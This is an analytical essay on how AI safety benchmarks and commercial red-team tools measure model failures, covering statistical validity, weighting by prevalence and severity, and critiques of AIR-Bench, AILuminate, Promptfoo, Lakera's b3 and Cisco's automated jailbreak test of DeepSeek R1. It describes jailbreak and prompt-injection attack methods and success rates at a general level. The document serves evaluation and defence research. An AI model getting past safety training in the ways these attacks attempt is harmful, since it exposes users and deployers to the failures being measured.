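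Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious failures, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence. A third possibility is that both methods mainly detect progress over time. If each company's newer models are better at nearly everything, any two reasonable tests will rank old models below new ones. Comparing models released in the same few months would be a harder check. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, which is reassuring, though both judges come from one of the four companies.

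### Weighting old benchmark scores by use

An outsider without the budget to replay conversations can combine published numbers instead. For each category, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of AIR-Bench prompts that Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse by the share of WildChat messages in that category. Their main table contains an error that reverses its most important comparison. In the table below, the second-to-last column gives the product of the printed figures, and the last column gives the result printed in the paper.

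| Category | Share of WildChat messages | Printed refusal rate | Recomputed | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 95.1% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

The last two rows are inconsistent because the main table swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, and also swaps their results, as the paper's appendix shows. The correct estimates are 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, which is the tenfold difference described earlier.

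The corrected calculation still assumes that the model fails as often on benchmark prompts as on real requests in the same category, and there are good reasons to doubt this. For *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) had language models draft prompts and people edit them so that each one makes its risky intention clear. They then reworded some in unusual dialects, or added claims of expert support, to make them more likely to get past safety training.

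Real requests look different from test prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that many users paste in jailbreaks that circulate online, often to obtain erotic stories. One such prompt appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, and a moderation tool flagged 62% of the responses. If many sexual requests arrive with jailbreaks like this, a failure rate from AIR-Bench could be too low, though it could be too high for users who ask plainly.

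The WildChat shares count messages that an automated moderation tool flagged as violent or sexual, which might include requests a model should answer, such as a novelist's request for a fight scene. The shares also depend on which tool is used. OpenAI's flagged 6.05% of users' messages and another flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

WildChat's users may also be unusual. They didn't need an account, and Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may attract people with requests they would avoid elsewhere. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, the same OpenAI tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages, less than half of WildChat's share.

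The failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT provide a rough check on the weighted estimate. Sexual content was the most common of the nine harmful failures in three of the four models, as the estimate would suggest, and came second to harassment in GPT-5.1. But it was only about 1.6 to 3.2 times as common as graphic violence, violent wrongdoing and extremism combined, whereas the weighted estimate for Haiku gives a ratio of nearly ten. The models, users and definitions all differ, so the check can't show which assumption failed. It supports using such weights to decide which category deserves attention first, but gives little support to the numerical estimates.

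In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate the copyright damages a medium-sized platform could expect to pay at about $10,000 a year. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on jailbroken copyright requests by the share of jailbreaks in WildChat, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries the platform receives in a year and the damages in a typical case. They offer the result only as an order of magnitude, but even that is doubtful, because they base typical damages on the average of the logarithms of past awards. A few awards were enormous, and if the awards follow a lognormal distribution, their ordinary average is about 13 times as high as the figure used.

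### Checking scores against other scores

Some researchers check a safety score by comparing it with scores on other tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with tests of knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks. After controlling for knowledge, it found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This is some evidence that AgentHarm measures more than general ability. But both tests involve refusing harmful requests, so their scores could correlate even if both poorly predict what happens when a company deploys an agent.

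Benchmark developers often lack the information needed to compare test scores with failures in real use. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety benchmarks often said they received no feedback on how anyone used their tests. Those working in industry said their companies' decisions are informed by separate evaluations made without public benchmarks. A company that has both the scores and the failure records could publish a comparison for each release, as Williams and colleagues propose, without releasing users' conversations.

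## What surveys find about the coverage of safety benchmarks

Anyone without records of failures in real use has to judge a public suite's coverage by how its makers built it. Several research groups have done this for many benchmarks by reading the papers, recording the same facts about each benchmark and tallying the results.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for benchmarks meant to reduce any kind of harm from AI. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. They worked in batches and stopped at 210 benchmarks because they had found no new kinds of practice since about the 160th.

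| What the benchmark does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of items | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly on a binary rate, such as safe or unsafe | 166 | 79% |
| Tests only single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for its severity levels | 14 | 7% |

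It is unclear what the 34% measures. The paper describes these benchmarks as specifying the risks they "uncover", which sounds like the risks they test. But its appendix also describes the category as risks "not covered", and the paper uses the figure to support a recommendation to document blind spots.

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 search for new examples of a familiar problem, for instance by automatically altering jailbreaks until one works. Five others cover problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two search for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

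Yu and colleagues consider this imbalance dangerous because a developer may make a model safe against the listed risks and miss the others. They want benchmarks to include open-ended searches for new failures. But testers need fixed items and a fixed scoring rule to compare models or check for regressions, so most suites will inevitably test known risks. The 81% figure is better evidence of developers' need for additional kinds of testing than of a fault in any particular suite.

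Binary scoring can also be adequate for estimating risk, because the share of unsafe responses is the failure rate the estimate requires, and a deployer can add prevalence and severity afterwards. It becomes a problem when one category mixes mild and grave failures. Naming a toxic chemical and explaining how to make it might each count as one failure on weapons, and no category weight can separate them later.

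Coding of this kind shows what a paper reports, which is only indirect evidence of whether its benchmark's scores are valid. A suite could cover its subject well without listing its omissions, and a carefully documented suite could still rank models wrongly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks validity more directly, by testing whether the scores of 56 benchmarks agree with other tests of the same thing and differ from tests of other things.

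The percentages are also less exact than they look. Yu and colleagues stopped searching when nothing new turned up, which is a sensible way to find the kinds of weakness that exist but doesn't produce a representative sample of benchmarks. Some of their coding is debatable. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test for the same kind of attack, yet they classed InjecAgent as testing known risks and AgentDojo as looking for new examples. They ask readers to treat the counts as indicating trends.

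### How items enter a benchmark

For estimating risk, how the makers chose the items matters more. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recorded how items were chosen for 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people base on it. Most of the benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning, and only about 8% concern alignment.

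About 55% of the benchmarks used targeted sampling at least in part, meaning the makers defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked items from it. About 46% used a rule to filter a larger collection. Only 17% used any random sampling, and 7% used nothing else. At least 27% took some items because they were available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles large numbers.

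Reweighting requires known inclusion probabilities, and the 17% is probably close to an upper limit on the share of these benchmarks that have them. Even a random sample represents only the collection it came from. For example, a random sample of jailbreaks from an online forum can be used to estimate how a model responds to that forum's jailbreaks, but a hospital would still need to know how often its patients use them to estimate its own risk.

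Two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Safety datasets appear to have the same weakness. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 of them and found very few that contain natural conversations between users and models. People, mostly the researchers who built the datasets, wrote about half of them by hand, and 113 of the 144 are entirely in English. Jailbreak datasets, which are growing in number, may represent skilled attackers, but they leave out vulnerable people who mean no harm.

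Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones. Good scores on three suites may therefore give a buyer less evidence than they seem to, because the suites can share items and gaps. Röttger and colleagues reasonably declined to rate the datasets' quality because the datasets serve different purposes, which also means that a buyer can't choose a suite from a count of features.

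### Scoring the risk of a wrong decision

An accurate benchmark can still lead a buyer to the wrong conclusion, for example if its name implies broader coverage than its items provide. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* introduces BenchRisk, a system for scoring how well benchmarks guard against such mistakes. The paper reviews the public documents of 26 benchmarks and lists 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 precautions.

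Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. A precaution reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set fraction, and the benchmark earns points for the reduction:

points = original severity − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

For example, if developers can run a test as often as they like, they can gradually tune a model to it. BenchRisk gives this failure mode a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, so a benchmark that does so earns 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points separately for five dimensions, including comprehensiveness, and rescales each total to a range of 0 to 100.

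Comprehensiveness scores were low, averaging about 40, with none above 59. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly to cover reasonably well.

The scores don't measure breadth, however. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests only whether models produce toxic text, tied for the highest score at 59, while AIR-Bench, with its 314 risk categories, got 43. BenchRisk rewards a match between what a benchmark's makers say it covers and what its items do cover, so makers can raise the score by claiming less. This helps a buyer who might otherwise take a "safe" label to mean safe in every respect, but not a buyer whose risks lie outside the narrower claim.

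The points also depend heavily on judgement. The developers chose the severities and reductions themselves, and when five of them separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. Several of the developers had also helped build AILuminate, which came first overall with an average of 74, against 61 for the runner-up. They started their list of failure modes with problems found while making AILuminate's predecessor, and they acknowledge that this could favour the benchmarks they scored first. Much of AILuminate's lead comes from keeping its prompts secret, and four benchmarks scored higher than it did on comprehensiveness.

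### AIR-Bench and AILuminate

AIR-Bench and AILuminate both started with a list of hazards and then collected items for each, instead of collecting difficult prompts and sorting them afterwards.

For AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues collected the risks named in eight government regulations, from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. They arranged these risks in four levels, from four broad groups down to 314 narrow categories. For each category, they produced five to ten basic prompts, then two reworded versions of each. The total of 5,694 prompts implies about 1,900 basic ones, or six per category, so the 18 prompts in a typical category are closer to six independent tests than to 18.

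Zeng and colleagues used this method to find gaps in three earlier benchmarks, comparing them with the 45 categories at the second-narrowest level. HarmBench covered 12 of the categories, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32. None of the three benchmarks tested automated decision-making, such as telling a bank whether to grant a loan, even though regulations in all three jurisdictions mention it.

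Regulations and policies are a good guide to what a developer may be held accountable for, but a weaker guide to how much harm each failure causes. They also change for reasons unrelated to risk. When OpenAI revised its policies in January 2024, it removed its specific rule on military uses. A benchmark based only on the new policy would have dropped that category, although nothing suggests that the hazard had disappeared.

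Ghosh and colleagues kept AILuminate's list much shorter, at 12 hazards. Five are physical, such as violent crime, and five are nonphysical, such as defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, are harmful only in some settings, so a deployer may leave them out. AILuminate has a secret official prompt set and a practice set of the same size, drawn at random from the same pool. Developers can use the practice set to find problems without seeing the official prompts. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the old ones.

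Two suites can cover the same topic and still measure different things. AILuminate accepts medical or legal advice if it includes a suitable disclaimer, without checking whether the advice is correct. AIR-Bench counts only refusals as safe, and its general rule gives no credit for a disclaimer on an otherwise harmful answer. In AIR-Bench's category for advice in regulated industries, Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused less than 20% of requests. They might have scored far better under AILuminate's rule, but neither score would show how often the advice was wrong.

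Most of AILuminate's grades are also limited as estimates of risk because they depend on a reference system. A model that violates the standard in 2% of responses earns "Very Good" if the reference does so in 4%. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1.2%, the unchanged model drops to "Fair". MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means a system's risk is no higher than the reference's within the tested scope, not that the system is free of risk.

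AILuminate's grades also apply only to the kinds of user its prompts represent. The prompts are artificial, and none represents an expert attacker. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under standard conditions, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons is developing a separate benchmark to measure this drop.

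### Why equal numbers don't give equal importance

AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts per hazard, and AIR-Bench has roughly equal numbers per narrow category. Equal allocation ensures that rare hazards get enough items. If MLCommons had instead divided 12,000 prompts among four kinds of request in proportion to their share of WildChat messages, sexual content would have received about 10,300 prompts and self-harm only 87. A model that passed all 87 could still fail on more than 3% of such requests, whereas passing 1,000 would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.3%.

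AILuminate's overall score gives each of its twelve hazards equal weight, whether the hazard comes up daily or almost never, and whether a failure causes embarrassment or death. Using the same number of items per category provides breadth, but averaging the results doesn't account for how common or severe each hazard is.

The weights also depend on how a benchmark's makers happened to divide the subject. AILuminate has separate hazards for sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content, which together make up a quarter of the score. Health, legal, financial and election advice share a single hazard. If its prompts are split evenly among the four, health advice accounts for 2% of the score. Giving each kind of advice its own 1,000 prompts would raise advice's total share of the score from 8% to 27%, with no change in the models or in how people use them.

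AIR-Bench has the same property on a larger scale. It divides hate speech by the characteristic attacked, including age, gender, occupation and genetic information, with separate prompts for each. Prohibitions that a regulation or policy lists in finer detail therefore count more in the average.

Equal allocation still makes sense because it makes each category's failure rate reasonably precise, and anyone who has those rates can reweight them. A letter grade or a word such as "Good" covers too wide a range of rates to be much use for reweighting.

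### Choosing weights for unknown future use

One objection is that nobody knows how people will use a model next year. Attackers switch to whatever works, and a company may turn a chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants. Yu and colleagues also discuss a broader objection, which they attribute to Dobbe, that AI failures emerge from complex interactions between people, institutions and software, so even well-calibrated frequencies may give false assurance.

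Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty. Engineers there use risk estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of danger, and they add safety margins for what the estimates leave out. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those industries can check their estimates against decades of accident records.

A stronger reply is that an equally weighted average also assumes a distribution, one that few people would choose deliberately. Testers have to assume some distribution, and they can state which one they used.

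Benchmark designers can begin by naming the target population. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark for American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. They took the frequency of each problem from a national health survey and based severity on a four-point clinical scale, which experts converted to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The survey is an imperfect guide because it measures how many teenagers have a problem rather than how many ask a chatbot about it, but readers can see where the frequencies came from and substitute better ones.

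Publishing the weights also lets readers check what drives a result. In scenarios about suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, and the gap arose because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. Per interaction, the estimated harm from Claude was about one and a half times that from GPT-5.6 Sol. A health agency deciding where to act first needs the total, while a school choosing a chatbot needs the figure per interaction.

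Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin for whatever the test missed. That could work for a suite of ordinary requests, but the margin is harder to justify for a suite of difficult ones, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, because the measured rate may already be far too high as an estimate of deployment risk.

Testers who are unsure of the weights can show the results under several sets of weights. In the invented example below, model A fails on 1% of items about health, 6% about sexual content and 1% about weapons. Model B fails on 3%, 2% and 1.5%, respectively. Each weight represents a category's share of potential harm, combining prevalence and severity.

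| Weights (health, sexual content, weapons) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Hospital: 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Companion app: 30%, 68%, 2% | 4.4% | 2.3% |

The equally weighted average favours B, but the hospital should choose A. Leaving aside weapons, where the models hardly differ, A is safer whenever health counts for more than twice as much as sexual content. A hospital can be confident that it does without knowing the exact weights or forecasting next year's traffic.

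If A had failed less often than B in every category, it would have been safer under any weights, so uncertainty about future use in those categories wouldn't have affected the ranking. That uncertainty would still have affected the estimate of risk. In this example, A's weighted failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%, depending on what people ask it and how much harm each failure does.

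## Commercial red-team tools, vendor reports and demonstrations

A company that deploys a chatbot can buy or download a red-team test instead of writing its own. Promptfoo and Giskard make software that attacks the customer's application automatically, while security companies such as Cisco, Lakera and Snyk publish rankings of well-known models. A vendor that also sells protection has a commercial reason to find failures, so buyers need to know how it chose its test items.

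### What the tools run by default

OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends Promptfoo to developers who want to uncover unsafe behaviour before deployment, and Promptfoo's default settings suit that purpose. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each covering one kind of failure, from hate speech to wrong drug doses. A few take their prompts from research datasets such as HarmBench. Most generate new prompts using a description of the customer's application.

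By default, Promptfoo runs a recommended set of plugins with five prompts each, according to its *Red team Configuration*. Five prompts can reveal a common failure but can't rule one out. An application that passes all five could still fail on up to 45% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence.

By default, Promptfoo sends each prompt as written, then applies two automated attack methods to it. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists the expected rise in attack success rate for each available method, and the two defaults are near the top, at 60–80% and 70–90%. Methods of this kind usually keep trying until they succeed or run out of budget, so the result is an any-of-K rate, which counts a prompt as a success if any of up to K attempts succeeds.

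The overall failure rate depends largely on the mix of plain prompts and attacks. Suppose an application fails on 5% of plain prompts and 70% of prompts under each attack method. If each method produces one attack per prompt, the default mix gives a failure rate of 48%. Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy* explains that users can leave out the plain prompts. Doing so raises this application's failure rate to 70%.

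Promptfoo doesn't choose prompts for its default test by past success, but its *Retry Strategy* describes an option that reuses prompts the same application failed earlier. This is a sensible regression check, but it makes scores hard to compare between applications because each is tested on its own past failures. Users can also change the grading instructions, for example to let a bank's chatbot mention funds by name as long as it gives no investment advice. A Promptfoo pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

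Giskard's scanner similarly uses one language model to write attacks from a description of the application and another to judge the replies. Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* warns that "a clean run is not a certificate", and the *Red teaming* guide for another toolkit, Strands Agents, gives much the same warning.

Giskard's Hub platform also reduces scan results to a single grade, as *Vulnerability Scanning* shows. A sample script in Giskard's *Launch vulnerability scans* checks whether an application earned an A or a B. That script scans only for prompt injection, so an A would be no evidence about self-harm or bad medical advice. A manager who sees only the grade could easily miss this limit.

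### Keeping the attacks that work

Lakera built b3, a security benchmark for the models inside AI agents, from attacks that had already succeeded (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking Agent Backbones*). Lakera ran a game in which 947 people attacked ten simulated applications, with each player randomly assigned one of seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the 210 with the highest average scores, spread evenly over the applications and three levels of defence.

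An attack scores 1 if it fully achieves its goal and 0 if it achieves nothing. The 210 selected attacks averaged 0.56, while those in the public dataset averaged 0.18. Bazinska and colleagues argue that a realistic security test needs strong attacks, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a skilled attacker could do. They acknowledge that their method can't estimate how often a malicious document would reach the model.

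They checked whether the selection rule affected the model ranking. The ranking stayed mostly the same when they tripled the number of attacks, took equal numbers of attacks from each model's players, or removed the strongest attacks before selecting. It changed more when a language model rewrote the attacks for ten new applications (a rank correlation of 0.75 with the original) and then rewrote them again for the old ones (0.57).

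Bazinska and colleagues report that these correlations are higher than those from about 97% and 90% of random rankings. Those percentages are consistent with a ranking of seven models. With all 34 models in the benchmark, a correlation of 0.57 would be higher than those from more than 99.9% of random rankings. The two checks therefore probably covered only a few models, and they are weaker evidence of a stable ranking than they appear.

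The selection could also unfairly lower the scores of the seven models whose responses decided which attacks were kept. Dropping each model's results on attacks that players had written against it left the ranking unchanged, but this doesn't remove all the bias, because all seven models influenced whether each attack was kept. More reassuringly, the seven had about the same average score as the other models.

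Snyk openly adjusts its test to keep models apart. Hofer, Fischer and Baader (2026), in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, explain that success rates fall towards zero as models improve, so that the measurement "loses resolution". Snyk then strengthens the automated attacker and adds harder tasks. For each harmful goal, the score is:

score = 1000 × min(2.5 × attack success rate, 1) × impact / 9

Impact runs from 0 to 9, and the formula rounds the result up to a whole number. A goal with the maximum impact scores 100 if attacks succeed 4% of the time and reaches the cap of 1,000 if they succeed 40% of the time or more. Hofer and colleagues care most about differences between low success rates because an attacker can retry, so they chose this cap.

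The formula includes severity, which most public suites leave out, but it has no term for how often attacks occur. Hofer and colleagues call the score a lower bound on a model's risk, which is fair if risk means what a stronger attacker could achieve. But the score isn't a lower bound on deployment risk, because an application that few people attack could cause very little harm even if most attacks would succeed.

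Changes to the items also make such scores hard to compare over time. Snyk's Evo product has used the new score to rate customers' models since August 17, 2026, according to Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026). Hofer and colleagues warn that a model's score can shift between test versions even if the model stays the same. Palo Alto Networks also constantly updates its proprietary attack library. A customer comparing this year's score with last year's should ask the vendor to rerun the old items.

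### Fifty prompts and DeepSeek R1

Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. They drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests uniformly at random and ran an automated attack on each. They counted an attack as successful if it found any jailbreak that worked, and people helped verify the results. All 50 attacks succeeded, at a total cost of less than $50.

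The exact 95% confidence interval for 50 successes in 50 trials runs from 92.9% to 100%. The sample was therefore large enough to show that this attack works on nearly all HarmBench requests, though it could fail on up to about 26 of the 400.

SecurityWeek reports an attack success rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other comparison models. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between R1 and o1, whose interval runs from about 15% to 40%. But the model at 96% differed from R1 by only two prompts. If the two models were equally vulnerable and two attacks failed, both would fail against the same model half the time, so it was partly luck that R1 was the only model that didn't resist a single attack.

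Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. The test couldn't establish this because the models differed in many other ways, including how much effort their developers had put into safeguards. Cisco also concluded that companies should use third-party guardrails (filters outside the model), but it didn't report testing R1 with one.

Cisco started with 50 harmful requests and used software to search for a jailbreak for each, but Fortune (2025) described the items as 50 common jailbreak prompts, which made the test sound like a fixed set of prompts. The 100% figure estimates how many HarmBench requests this search could get past R1, not how often R1 would answer someone who asked directly.

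Those two rates can differ greatly. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's 2026 test of the later model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that the model blocked every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. The test used a different model and different prompts from Cisco's, so it doesn't replicate Cisco's test. Still, a tester could have reported almost any failure rate for V4-Pro by changing the proportion of plain requests to attacks.

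### Cisco's larger test in 2026

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models for Cisco with 2,006 single prompts each, about 40 times as many as in the R1 test. They also ran 6,986 attacks in longer conversations. This time Cisco chose the prompts partly for their high attack success rates and partly for breadth. Conley and Chang say the results don't estimate real-world prevalence. Readers can't correct for the selection without each prompt's inclusion probability.

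The table shows five of the models. The last column applies the formula from Cisco's public leaderboard, which Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced. The formula gives equal weight to resistance in single prompts and in conversations.

| Model | Attack success, single prompts | Attack success, conversations | Combined resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 86% |
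| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 54% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 39% |

In conversations, attacks succeeded less often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite than against any of the other 14 models, but it did badly on single prompts. It would rank above GPT-5.4 if conversations made up more than about 65% of the score. Conley and Chang conclude that single prompts are a poor guide to how a model handles a persistent attacker. The results support this, although the two tests appear to use different items, so some of the difference between their results may come from how Cisco selected the items.

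Each model faced about 466 attacks in conversations, with about five attacks per conversation, so the uncertainty is also larger than it would be with 466 separate conversations. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 2.9 percentage points if the attacks were independent, and 6.3 points if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. Eight models scored between 7.9% and 16.2%, so their order is uncertain.

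Large differences are much more credible than small ones. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5% on the same test. A developer choosing between the two settings can learn a lot from that comparison.

### What vendors gain from failures

Dramatic failures in safety tests attract potential buyers of security products. In its post on R1, Cisco recommended third-party guardrails and noted that its test resembled the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the findings from the 15-model test would also inform that product. This commercial link doesn't establish that Cisco picked items to frighten customers, and the R1 test is evidence against this, because Cisco drew the requests at random from a public benchmark that other researchers had built.

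Organisations with no security product to sell also publish striking results. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Research organisations also benefit from attention, but these results suggest that some models really are easy to break.

A leaderboard is more useful to buyers, and attracts more of them, if its scores are far apart. Lakera ranked 14 models in June 2025 with risk scores from 23.86 to 91.88. Twelve of them scored between 60 and 92, so the other two, both Claude models, accounted for more than half of the range. Lakera described the index as realistic and comprehensive, which encourages readers to treat a score as an estimate of risk. Snyk's decision to add harder tasks serves the same commercial interest, but it also has an ordinary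 scientific explanation, and OpenAI replaced its saturated tests for much the same reason.

Vendors also benefit if a customer's score improves after a purchase. Conley and Chang advise companies to fix the categories with the highest attack success rates first and then measure again. This helps repair a system, but the change in score is a poor measure of the product because of regression to the mean. Suppose an application fails 20% of the time in each of 20 categories, and a scan tests each with 50 prompts. The category with the worst result will show a failure rate of about 31% on average. In a second scan with fresh prompts, that category will average about 20%, even if the customer has changed nothing.

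Buyers should check whether the choice of items exaggerates such improvements, though Cisco doesn't describe choosing items for that purpose. They can run the same fresh items with and without the product. They should also include harmless requests, such as the alarmingly worded questions in XSTest, which Promptfoo offers as a plugin.

Some vendors have made their work easier to check. Sambamoorthy and colleagues say Cisco publishes its leaderboard's scoring method and tests models without added guardrails. Lakera built b3 with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and released the code, but withheld the 210 strongest attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning models to them. The Cloud Security Alliance is combining results from several outside firms under one method, with an index that shows how much evidence supports each score. These measures give any one company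 less room to shape a result, but they don't replace an independent replication with newly drawn items.

### Systems missing from the results

Publishers also choose which systems to report on. MLCommons lists three systems that qualified for AILuminate but don't appear in its results: a preview of Grok 3 from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and a version of Llama modified by NVIDIA. Their providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. MLCommons doesn't say which did which.

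The same page shows grades for three other systems, all "Good" or "Very Good", so anywhere from 50% to 100% of the six systems would earn at least "Good". The omitted systems may have done well, and a provider can have legal or technical objections to a test. But if providers with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published grades will make the market look safer than it is. MLCommons does at least name the omitted systems, so readers can see which grades are missing.

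A security vendor could create the opposite bias by publishing only its most alarming result. If it tests ten models with 50 prompts each, and each model has a 96% chance of failing any given prompt, the chance that at least one model fails all 50 is about 75%. A report on that model alone would make it look uniquely unsafe. Cisco published results for its comparison models alongside those for R1, so readers could see that another model had done almost as badly.

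### What one verified failure proves

Demonstrating a weakness takes far less evidence than ranking models. If a tester gets a harmful answer from a model, records the exact version and settings, and reproduces the failure, the weakness exists. It doesn't matter how the tester found it or whether the tester sells guardrails. A single case like this refutes a claim that a safeguard always works.

Hofer and colleagues describe a simulated HR assistant that can look up any employee's salary. The database doesn't check who is asking, so only the model's refusal protects the records. If the assistant reveals a colleague's pay even once, the company has good reason to add a permission check. The fix is the same whether this happens in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand, though knowing the rate would help the company decide how urgently to act.

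The demonstration puts almost no limits on that rate. Even if the tester had picked one conversation at random and it had failed, the 95% lower limit on the failure rate would be only 5%. If the tester searched through thousands of attempts and published the best one, the rate could be far lower. Vendors could make their demonstrations more informative by also publishing the number of attempts. Lakera did this for its game, in which about 5.6% of the distinct attacks succeeded. That figure is a poor estimate for ordinary users because the players were motivated and could learn from each attempt, but a defender can learn much more from it than from the 210 best attacks alone.
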